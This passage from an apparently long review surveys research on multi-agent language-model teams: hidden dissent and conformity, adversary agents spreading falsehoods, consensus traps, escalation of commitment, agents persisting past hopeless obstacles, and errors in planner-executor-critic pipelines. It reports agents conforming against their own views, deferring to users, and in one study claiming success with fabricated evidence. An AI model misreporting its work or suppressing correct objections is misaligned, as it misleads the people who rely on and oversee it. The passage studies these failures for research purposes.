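In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the model as it answered questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer Madrid, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. An agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. If the agent switches to Rome while Spain is still present in its internal activity, it is still working out the premise of its old answer.

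Ni and Zou read this activity with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates from a model's intermediate layers which words it is likely to produce. They scored how often the original premise ranked among the top 100 of the model's 128,000 or more tokens, minus how often an unrelated place did. The table shows the scores for agents that gave in, both when they could see their own first answer and when it was hidden.

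| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Most of the evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities, because agents running three of the four models never gave in on the capital-city questions.

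In the two Qwen models, the old premise could still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened its signal in agents that had given in, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8–9% when they did the same at an unrelated place. They chose the signal strength after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat high. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

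None of this shows that the agents still believed their first answer. A model may work out Spain only because the question requires it, and the scores with the first answer hidden suggest that this happens. Agents that gave in also represented the place behind their peers' wrong answer more often than an unrelated one, so on average both premises were present. A low score is weak evidence that an agent abandoned its first answer. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer whatever they believed, the original premise scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.04 or less in the other models. Those agents had been given no reason to change their minds, though they also didn't need to work out their own answer.

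A simpler test is to ask the agent in private. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them were adversaries that kept asserting the same plausible falsehood. The other agents ran one of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B. At the end, 0.6% of these other agents gave the false answer in private when there was no adversary, 44.8% when there was one, and 60.5% when there were three.

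With three adversaries, ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message usually hedged or ignored the claim. Agents whose private answer was still right explicitly rejected the falsehood in only 61.9% of their turns, so the chat didn't show much opposition either.

Huang and colleagues privately asked each agent for an answer based on its knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have been reporting what the group had said. They therefore asked again for the agent's own view, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. This doesn't prove that the agents had formed a lasting belief. The models' weights never changed, and almost none of the agents gave the false answer before the discussion, so an agent restarted without the chat would presumably get it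 right again.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which agents dissented in private but conformed in public. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy, and the prompts gave 16 of them reasons to oppose it. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 64–94% of these opponents made only neutral or supportive statements. The prompts had told them that they wanted to fit in and that most others seemed to approve, but 52–92% still conformed after YS removed both statements. When an open dissenter asked whether anyone else had concerns, opposition rose substantially in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the models and in 48% for GPT-4o.

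The two studies probably differ because YS's agents had their private objections written into their instructions, where discussion couldn't remove them. Huang and colleagues' agents had only what the model knew, and the adversaries' messages competed with that directly. An ordinary team could show either pattern, which would affect its chances of recovering from a wrong majority.

### When does a correct minority grow?

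Mansuri and colleagues modelled this mathematically. Suppose nearly every agent in a large team holds the wrong one of two answers. An agent that holds the right one then always sees a wrong majority. It states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate, and if it does, it internalises that answer with probability a. The correct minority therefore loses a share ca of its members in each round.

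With probability 1 − c, the agent states the right answer instead. Everyone it can see disagrees, so it reconsiders with probability ρ. It then reaches the right answer with probability r and the wrong one otherwise, so the minority loses another (1 − c)ρ(1 − r). But the other agents can now see a right answer, and each reconsiders with a probability proportional to the share of dissent it sees. Across the team, one visible dissenter prompts ρ reconsiderations on average, and a share r of these reach the right answer, which adds (1 − c)ρr to the minority.

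Together these terms give the factor by which the correct minority grows each round:

growth factor = 1 − ca + (1 − c)g, where g = ρ(2r − 1)

Here g is the net correction rate. The minority grows if (1 − c)g, the net gain from speaking up, is larger than ca, the loss from internalising. They are equal at the critical withholding rate:

c* = g/(g + a)

Suppose agents internalise half of the answers they state against their own view (a = 0.5), always reconsider when everyone disagrees with them (ρ = 1), and are right 80% of the time when they do (r = 0.8). Then g = 0.6 and c* = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55.

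| Withholding rate c | Loss from internalising | Net gain from speaking up | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 0.545 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

These factors slightly overstate how fast the minority grows or shrinks, because agents respond to what the others said in the previous round. With that delay, the minority in this example grows to 1.11 times its size each round at c = 0.4 and shrinks to 0.87 times its size at c = 0.7, but the threshold stays the same.

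Withholding alone can't trap a team in a wrong answer. If a = 0, then c* = 1, and a correct minority survives however rarely it speaks, because its members keep their answers. When the withholding rate is above c*, unanimity on the right answer and unanimity on the wrong one are both stable, and which one the team reaches depends on how many agents start out right. With more than two options, the agents who are wrong can split among different answers, and teams can recover at higher withholding rates.

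### Do real teams have such a threshold?

In August and September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Their main task was a hidden profile in which a panel of five agents chose between two job candidates. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could share one of its private notes. The researchers told some panels to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, told others to value agreement, and gave the rest neither instruction.

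Telling agents to value agreement raised their withholding rate. The higher a team's withholding rate was relative to its own critical rate, the less discussion improved on the first vote. This also held on HiddenBench and on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, and most on MedEInst, where even the crucial clue is weak compared with the shared case description. Some withholding may therefore be sensible caution about weak evidence.

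The best evidence that withholding causes the loss comes from an experiment on four of the models, with predictions registered in advance. When the researchers' software replaced every public answer with the majority's (c = 1), discussion brought almost no gain. When it replaced each with the agent's private answer (c = 0), only GPT-4o-mini gained more than before. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

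Internalisation held back the models that reason before answering. They withheld less than the others, but their private answers moved to the majority so often that they stayed above their critical rate even when instructed to be honest. Switching reasoning off (or, for Gemini, turning it down as far as possible) lowered the internalisation rate or left it unchanged. The net correction rate and the gain from discussion rose in all six models tested this way. But the panels only had to count positive findings about each candidate, so the result may not carry over to problems that are hard to solve without reasoning.

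The reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own recommendation. Teams running GPT-4o-mini more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but used it less well. A team's accuracy is roughly the rate at which it shares enough evidence multiplied by the rate at which it then answers correctly. A team that shares enough evidence on 50% of tasks and answers 80% of those correctly will be right on about 40% of all tasks, the same as a team that shares enough on 80% and answers half of those correctly.

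This selective sharing complicates the idea of internalisation. In most rounds counted as withholding by reasoning models, the shared notes favoured the majority's answer and the agent had privately moved to it too. Such an agent may have been following the evidence its colleagues had selected, not just deferring to their numbers. Telling it to speak up wouldn't help, because it no longer disagrees, and it would need to see the unshared notes.

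The model fits worst on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents. The estimated net correction rate was negative in every MuSiQue setting, so c* was zero and the model predicted that no team would recover from a wrong start, but some did. Mansuri and colleagues point out that agents wrote their answers as free text, which makes wrong answers less likely to match, and that a document stays visible once an agent shares it.

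The model also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong first majority on the other tasks. These recoveries happened when hidden clues reached the team, and the equations have no term for new evidence. The model also assumes that agents reconsider in proportion to the dissent they see, but this pattern appeared in the logs in only a minority of settings. The model is therefore better at ranking teams by how much they will gain from discussion than at predicting how often a given team will recover.

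### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Other researchers leave private answers out and model only the pull of numbers. Maya Okawa does so in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, with the model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B, so that m = 1 means everyone chooses A and m = −1 means everyone chooses B. Then, for a large group:

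m(t + 1) = tanh[(J m(t) + h)/T]

J is the strength of conformity, h is each agent's own bias towards A, and T is the amount of randomness in its choices. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. In experiments, Okawa controls T with the sampling temperature, which determines how often a language model picks something other than its most likely output.

Take J = 1 and a slight bias of h = 0.05, and start with an even split:

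| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m at T = 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| m at T = 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At T = 0.5, about 98% of the agents end up choosing A, although only 55% would have chosen it if they had ignored one another. At T = 2, the split stays near 52 to 48. For small values, tanh(x) is close to x, so each round multiplies a small lead by about J/T. A lead doubles at T = 0.5 and halves at T = 2, and the tipping point is J/T = 1.

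In Choi and colleagues' proof that debate leaves the expected belief unchanged, agents give an answer in proportion to the weight behind it. An agent that follows the tanh rule at T = 0.5 is instead more likely to choose the majority answer than the majority's share would suggest. Even with no bias, a group in which 60% choose A moves to 69% and then to 82%.

Under the same equation, a group can get stuck on the option its members like less. With T = 0.5 and the same slight bias towards A, a group that starts with 75% choosing B ends with about 97% choosing it. Any starting share for B above about 55% leads to the same result. If the bias is larger than about 0.27, the group moves to A from any start.

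In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) looked for such traps in nine models, using 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In each step, one of 50 agents saw what all the others supported and stated its own choice. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The share choosing each side followed the tanh curve closely for almost every model and pair.

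For one pair of options, groups running Gemma 3 27B always moved to "gender self-identification" when the agents started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", the runs ended on different sides, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed there. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels could not be trapped this way, because they returned to renewables from any starting split. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the pairs could trap groups running Gemma or Gemini, and 30% could trap groups running ChatGPT.

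A group can stay trapped even after the cause is removed. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured side of the gender question, waited for the group to switch, and then removed them. The remaining 50 agents kept their new position, although none could remember the removed agents. The paper describes this as a risk from small numbers of adversaries, but the 35 agents made up 41% of the combined group.

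### Does this happen when agents make real decisions?

Okawa ran two experiments on more realistic tasks. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000, then read one another's portfolios and revised their own over seven rounds. At temperatures below 0.5, the share of US stocks rose within one or two rounds and then stayed level. At higher temperatures it rose less. In the second, a group of six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether an answer written by GPT-3.5 or one written by GPT-4 was better. At low temperatures, groups of each model came to favour their own model's answers, and their agreement with human judges fell.

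The judging result is more informative because human ratings give some measure of what a good decision would have been, whereas a portfolio with many US stocks isn't necessarily a mistake. Okawa also found that more concentrated groups earned lower returns relative to a world stock index, but measured returns over only about five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026. A short-lived movement in US stocks could have produced the difference.

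Low temperature also makes each agent pick its favourite option almost every time, so copies of one model will agree even if they never communicate. In the equation, m approaches 1 as T approaches 0 for any positive bias, even when J = 0. The evidence for conformity is therefore the rise in bias from round to round, not the final agreement.

That distinction matters for some models in particular. When Okawa fitted the equation to 11 models on a task about gender stereotypes, DeepSeek V3 had the strongest conformity, while the GPT models had negative values, which means that they leaned slightly away from the others' choices. If GPT agents end up unanimous on such a task, they may simply share a bias. Raising the temperature would reduce both kinds of agreement, but it also makes each agent's own answer less reliable. (Okawa also reports less bias in groups that mix models or temperatures,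 a remedy discussed later.)

### Are larger groups harder to trap?

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, adding ordinary agents did little to protect a group from an adversary's false claim. When one adversary faced a single ordinary agent, that agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. When one adversary faced nine ordinary agents and wrote only a tenth of the messages, 39.3% of them did, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that had accepted the claim may have helped spread it. With three adversaries, an agent that hadn't yet switched to the false answer did so in 9% of rounds when no ordinary peer had switched before it, and in 66% when at least five had. Some false claims are easier to believe and win over more agents to begin with, which must account for part of that increase.

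The number of agents can also change which answer a group settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their own last five exchanges, and none sees the whole group. To simulate thousands of agents without querying the model for every choice, the researchers recorded how likely it was to choose each word for all 1,365 possible memories, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

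Agents running GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs. Groups of ten did so in 72.0% of runs, groups of 100 in 98.1% and groups of 1,000 in 100%. A few lucky matches can fill everyone's memory with either word in a small group. This luck averages out as groups grow, so a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result.

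Interaction can even reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". This can happen because an agent's preference may change after a mixed set of exchanges. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of words, large Llama groups often failed to agree at all. So a developer who tests one agent or a team of three can't assume that a team of 100 will have the same bias.

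Flint and colleagues' agents meet one at a time, but members of a debate usually see everyone's answers at once, and theories conflict on how group size affects conformity in that case. In Okawa's full equation, the influence of each visible peer adds up, so larger groups should conform more. De Marzo and colleagues' equation uses only the majority's share, so size should make no difference. Yet an earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and García found that groups running Llama 3 70B stopped reaching consensus at about 50 agents, while more capable models still reached it with 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) shows that the equation allows such a limit only if agents respond less strongly to the same majority share as the group grows. It attributes the weaker response to models' limited ability to identify the balance of opinion in a long list.

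### What the models assume

The theories describe different kinds of group, so a result from one may not apply to another:

| | What an agent responds to | Is one answer right? | Can public and private answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansuri and colleagues | The majority it sees, and visible dissent | Yes | Yes |
| Okawa | Others' answers in the last round | Optional, as a pull towards the right answer | No |
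| De Marzo and colleagues | Everyone's current opinion | No | No |
| Flint and colleagues | Its last five exchanges | No | No |

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) makes an even stronger assumption, that each exchange between two agents moves the group's average in the same direction. In its model, these shifts add up to confident agreement on a false claim, whatever the agents thought at first. De Marzo and colleagues' experiments contradict this as a general rule, because their groups often ended on different sides depending on where they started. The conclusion may still hold for a claim that agents consistently find easier to accept than to reject.

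A group that settles on one of two equally good words, or on one side of a political question, hasn't made a factual error, so the direct evidence that teams get stuck on wrong answers comes mainly from Mansuri and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Okawa's judging experiment. Mansuri and colleagues' model is the only one in the table that distinguishes a team whose correct members stay quiet from a team that has no correct members left.

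All four theories, like Choi and colleagues' proof, leave out the reasons that agents give. Mansuri and colleagues' teams sometimes escaped a wrong majority that their equations treated as permanent, and they did so when a missing piece of evidence reached the group.

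## Do agents stick to an early plan or a failing course of action?

New evidence can lead a team to drop a wrong answer, but an entrenched team doesn't act on it. The gem team, for example, keeps its order for 560 display boxes despite the museum's inventory. Psychologists have studied similar behaviour in people for half a century, mostly under the name "escalation of commitment".

### Why do people keep investing in failures?

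The classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students each played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that an earlier executive had made this choice. All of them then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

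Students who had picked a division themselves and then seen it fail gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three conditions, the averages were between $8 million and $9.5 million.

Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning that people invest more to prove their first decision was right. Another explanation is the sunk cost effect, in which people don't want to waste what has already gone into a project, whoever spent it. A third is that people carry on because the project seems nearly finished, which can be sensible. If a bridge needs another $10 million and will then be worth $15 million, the company should finish it, however much it has already spent.

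*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), sorts the causes of escalation into features of the project, the decision maker's psychology, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. Staw's experiment varied only two things, so a person or model that passes his test could still escalate for other reasons.

His result has also been hard to replicate. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in a public atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

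Groups can also escalate their commitment to a failing course of action, sometimes more than individuals do. *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001) used a modified version of Staw's task and found that groups of three put more money into a failing course of action than individuals did, but only after several consecutive decisions. *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* found that groups escalate when they were responsible for an earlier, related investment. However, *The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment* reports three experiments in which members of larger teams felt less committed. These findings are compatible because discussion can push a group towards a more extreme choice than its members would make alone, even if each member feels less bound by the first decision.

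### Does a language model escalate?

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, August 2025) adapted Staw's task for OpenAI's o4-mini. In the first study, one agent made the decision alone, 500 times in each condition. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first investment | How the division did | Students (Staw) | o4-mini |
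|---|---|---|---|
| The decision maker | Badly | About $13 million | $4.65 million |
| The decision maker | Well | About $9 million | $14.41 million |
| Someone else | Badly | About $9 million | $5.18 million |
| Someone else | Well | About $8 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini moved money away from failing divisions, and did so slightly more when it had chosen the division itself, which is the opposite of what Staw found. The prompt may be partly responsible. It conveyed responsibility by saying that the executive's job depended on sound judgement, which could encourage caution as much as self-justification. The task is also famous enough that o4-mini may have learned about it in training.

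In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. When the vice president wanted to reinvest in a division that had failed, the model supported this in none of 500 runs. The other results are hard to interpret. The paper describes its measure as support for escalation, but the highest rate, 85.8%, came when the vice president proposed moving money to the other division, which isn't escalation. If the measure is instead agreement with the vice president, the model backed only 12.6% of proposals to move money out of a failing division, which would be odd given the first study.

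Only the third study concerns teams. Two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division and then decided. They escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%) when they were peers who decided jointly, compared with 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one agent decided and the other only advised. Barkett and colleagues conclude that deliberation between peers may amplify bias instead of correcting it.

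The difference between the two kinds of pair is large, and the paper's significance test matches these counts. But the study had no single agent under the same protocol, such as one that reconsidered three times before deciding. The first study can't provide this comparison, because it reports amounts of money and the main text doesn't say how much counts as escalation. If escalation means giving the failed division more than half the money, the agent working alone never escalated after its own choice failed, since it never gave that division more than $8 million. Pairs would then be much worse than a single agent, though the longer prompts or extra rounds could explain the difference.

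The reported allocations also contain an error. The paper gives the mean share of money going to Consumer Products, one of the two divisions, as 0.462 for pairs with an adviser, 0.992 for peers, and 0.487 overall. But the two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall mean should be 0.728. The two group figures are identical to the escalation rates, so someone probably copied them into the wrong column. As a result, we don't know how much money the peers put into the failing division. The paper's discussion also counts this study among those in which the model decided rationally, despite the peers' escalation rate of 0.992.

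The fourth study again used a single agent, o4-mini, and gave it the role of an executive under heavy pressure. The executive had championed a declining division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But the study had no version without these pressures, and the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division, so the result may show only that o4-mini can play the character it is given.

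### What keeps a search agent on the wrong track?

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) reports a more recent experiment on ten models, with a task closer to what agents do at work. Xiao and Yu wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events. An agent had to answer a question by searching a collection and choosing which results to open. They changed one thing about how each agent started: which document came first in the results, a record of earlier failed searches, or a wrong guess from the user. The table shows the harm from each in percentage points.

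| Model | More wrong answers when the misleading document came first | Fewer changes of strategy after failed searches | Loss of accuracy after a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | Not tested | Excluded |
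| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

The results in the first column are less bad than they look. Agents had only three tool calls, and the first page of results had one document for the right answer, one for the wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. In Xiao and Yu's printed example, the right answer is the one that three documents support and two contradict. An agent that has seen one document on each side has little reason to prefer either answer, and several models usually declined to choose. When agents received all the evidence at once, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

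The second column is the closest to escalation of commitment. In one of these tasks, the agent has to find which organisation the curator of an event founded. It can find the answer by looking up a delegation to the event, but not by looking up the event's organising committee. Before the agent started, the researchers filled its history with ten steps of searching for the committee. For comparison, they gave other agents an equally long history of irrelevant searches, or no history.

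Qwen3-Next moved to the productive route in every run with no history, in 87% of runs with an irrelevant history, and in only 23.5% of runs with a history of failed searches. So the longer prompt accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop, and the failed searches for the remaining 63.5. The other models still changed route more than 80% of the time.

Staw's explanation predicts that agents will persist more with their own failed work than with someone else's. To test this, Xiao and Yu gave agents notes summarising the same failed steps, and told some that the work was their own and others that it came from a previous assistant. This made no detectable difference in any of the ten models. The largest difference was in Qwen3-Next, which changed route slightly less often when the work was described as someone else's. Together with o4-mini's results when it worked alone, this is evidence against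 self-justification as the reason language models persist. However, one sentence about who did the work is a weak way to create responsibility, and these agents had no reputation to protect.

A simpler explanation is that failed searches fill the prompt with names and leads, which the model then follows. If so, handing a stuck task to another agent that also reads the old notes won't help much. A fresh agent given only the question and the evidence found so far might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

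The wrong guess was just a sentence in which the user named an answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. It caused errors at different stages. The two GPT models found the opposing evidence much less often, at least partly because they searched for the name the user had suggested. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax mostly opened it and still made more mistakes. (The agents may also have been deferring to the user, which is different from becoming attached to a hypothesis.)

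This affects which remedies work. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer made Qwen3-Next open such evidence 22.5 percentage points more often and raised its accuracy by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, though it opened hardly any more of this evidence. MiniMax opened more of it, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Committing before looking

An agent can also get stuck by acting before it has looked at enough evidence. This is difficult to detect from a model's internal activity. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (June 2026), Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required looking up facts, and compared the model's internal activity at the fourth step. When this activity was more similar across the ten runs, their lengths also varied less (a correlation of −0.35).

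Despite the paper's title, this doesn't show that the agents had committed too soon. The similarity of the retrieved text across runs was a better predictor of how much the runs varied (−0.63), and after the researchers controlled for it, the internal measure added nothing detectable. Questions that the agent consistently got wrong also looked much like those it got right. Mehta and Datta say that they measure stability, not correctness. When they told the agent to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but it was no more accurate.

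Coding agents provide better evidence, because a program can log what they read before they edit anything. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, built a tool that holds back an edit until the agent has done certain checks. A language model first lists what the agent should examine for the particular bug, such as other code that calls the function it wants to change. Ordinary software then compares this list with the agent's log and, if anything is missing, postpones the edit and lists what the agent still needs to examine.

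The table shows how many of 500 real bugs the agents fixed on their first attempt.

| Model | Agent software | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% |

The agents also used up to 12% fewer tokens, presumably because they spent less time on bad edits. Some of the gain may come from the list itself, which shows the agent where to look. But Xu and colleagues found that an equivalent summary in ordinary prose helped less than conditions the software could check.

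### Carrying on when the plan has failed

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs in which agents worked on command-line tasks without intervention. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the error that decided its outcome came at step 7. The first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16.

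In one run, GPT-5's command to move into a project's folder failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. It got its first error message 21 steps later. For most of that time the agent had no evidence against its plan, so this isn't entrenchment in the sense used here. Of the decisive errors, 30.7% came from an unchecked assumption and only 4.1% from ignoring contrary evidence.

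After the last point at which recovery still seemed possible, agents stopped quickly in only 18% of the failed runs. In 24% they mainly tried to fix the wrong problem, and in 15% they kept repeating the same approach. In the rest, they ran checks that could no longer help or claimed success with fabricated evidence. These labels depend on hindsight that an agent doesn't have during a run, since Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if they saw no later recovery in it.

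Agents recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs. They received error signals about equally often in successful and failed runs, but responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent can hardly recover from an error without responding to it.

Researchers can avoid relying on hindsight by creating the obstacle themselves and recording when the agent has seen enough to recognise it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took bug-fixing tasks that agents could solve and added obstacles, some of which only a person could remove, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each obstacle, they defined in advance what evidence would show that the agent needed help.

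With these permanent obstacles, agents had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until they hit a limit, usually the maximum of 80 steps. Because the agents already had the evidence in their own logs, this is a clear sign of entrenchment in single agents.

The share of runs that hit a limit was also surprisingly easy to reduce. It fell to 6.7% when Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The agents could already stop and report that their work was unverified, so the improvement came from making a handover an explicit option. The tool had a small drawback, as agents in ten runs gave up on temporary faults that would have cleared after another try.

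Persistence varied widely between models, so results from one model are weak evidence about another. With the new tool, the share of Kimi K2.5's runs that hit a limit fell by 73 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never hit a limit even without the tool, though they still made 10 or 11 unnecessary calls on average. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool.

### When is it rational to keep a plan?

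An agent that drops its plan at every setback can be as unhelpful as one that never drops it. Tewari (November 2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when each response is best. Let V be the value of the best new plan that is still available. The payoffs are:

repair = V − loss in quality − cost of repair − σ × steps changed by the repair

replan = V − cost of planning − σ × steps changed by the new plan

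abandon = W

Here W is the value of giving up or asking a person for help, and σ is the loss that each changed step causes for others who rely on the plan. The formula doesn't include what the agent has already spent, so a sunk cost is never a reason to continue.

Suppose that new evidence upsets part of the gem exhibition plan. A repair would cost 2 and leave a plan worth 4 less than a new one, and would change 4 steps. A new plan would cost 3 and change 24 steps. Repairing therefore loses 6 + 4σ and replanning loses 3 + 24σ. The two are equal when σ = 3/20, or 0.15:

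| Cost to others per changed step (σ) | Loss from repairing | Loss from replanning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Replan |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 | Replan |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | Repair |

At σ = 0.2 the team should keep its current plan even though it could make a better one, because too many other people or agents have organised their work around the current plan. If both losses are greater than V − W, the team should abandon the goal. Chen and colleagues' blocked agents were in this situation, because they could not succeed by repairing their plan or by making a new one.

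Tewari proves that, under fairly general assumptions, an agent should repair a plan when the damage is below some threshold and replan or abandon it when the damage is above. The damage includes every later step that depends on a broken one. In a plan of 30 sequential steps, one broken step chosen at random means rechecking 15.5 steps on average, including the broken one. If the same 30 steps form five separate chains of six, the average is 3.5. Plans with long chains of dependent steps therefore reach the threshold sooner.

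A second version of the model lets problems build up over time. If every revision takes some effort, the agent should ignore small problems and continue with a plan that it would no longer choose from scratch. To show entrenchment, a researcher therefore has to show that the agent kept an inferior plan even though changing it would have been worth the effort. Chen and colleagues' experiment does this, because further attempts could not succeed. Staw's does it less clearly, since a struggling division might have needed more money.

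Tewari checks the proofs numerically but doesn't fit the model to data from real agents. The theory also models a single decision maker and represents everyone else only by σ. Still, it suggests why teams may need to be more reluctant to change plans than single agents. If each changed step carries a penalty of 0.05 for every agent that relies on it, σ is 0.1 when two agents share a plan, and the team should replan. When four agents share it, σ is 0.2, and the team should repair the plan.

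### How much of this applies to teams?

Barkett and colleagues' third study was the only language model experiment in this section with more than one agent. It used pairs of agents running the same 2025 model, and each pair made one joint decision. In the 2001 study of people, groups escalated more than individuals only after repeated decisions. No experiment in this section tested whether this also happens with agents.

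A better test would give the same failing project to a single agent, the team that planned it and a new team, and let each make several decisions as bad news arrives. If the new team persists as much as the original team, the cause is probably something in the notes that both have read. If only the original team persists, responsibility for the plan may matter. The test would also have to record which agents saw the bad news, because an agent that receives only its own part of a faulty plan may never learn that the plan is failing.

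## What happens to errors and objections in a hierarchy of agents?

Suppose a planner, an executor and a critic prepare the gem exhibition. The planner wrongly calculates that the museum needs 560 display boxes, the executor writes the order, and the critic reviews it before it goes to the supplier. The planner could catch the mistake by redoing the sum, and the executor by solving the puzzle itself. The critic can catch it only if it also sees the puzzle. If it sees just the plan and the order, it will find 560 in both and approve them.

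Agents have to pass objections up the hierarchy. If the executor gets 595, the order stands unless a more senior agent learns of the disagreement and takes it seriously.

### How often do later agents repair a bad start?

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, October 2025) tested this sequence of planner, executor and critic with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned to the roles in eight combinations. The "plan" was only a first answer to a multiple-choice question. The executor saw it before answering, and the critic saw both answers. The table shows how often the planner's answer was wrong.

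| Planner | Exam questions (AGIEval) | Logic (LogiQA) | Programming (PythonIO) |
|---|---|---|---|
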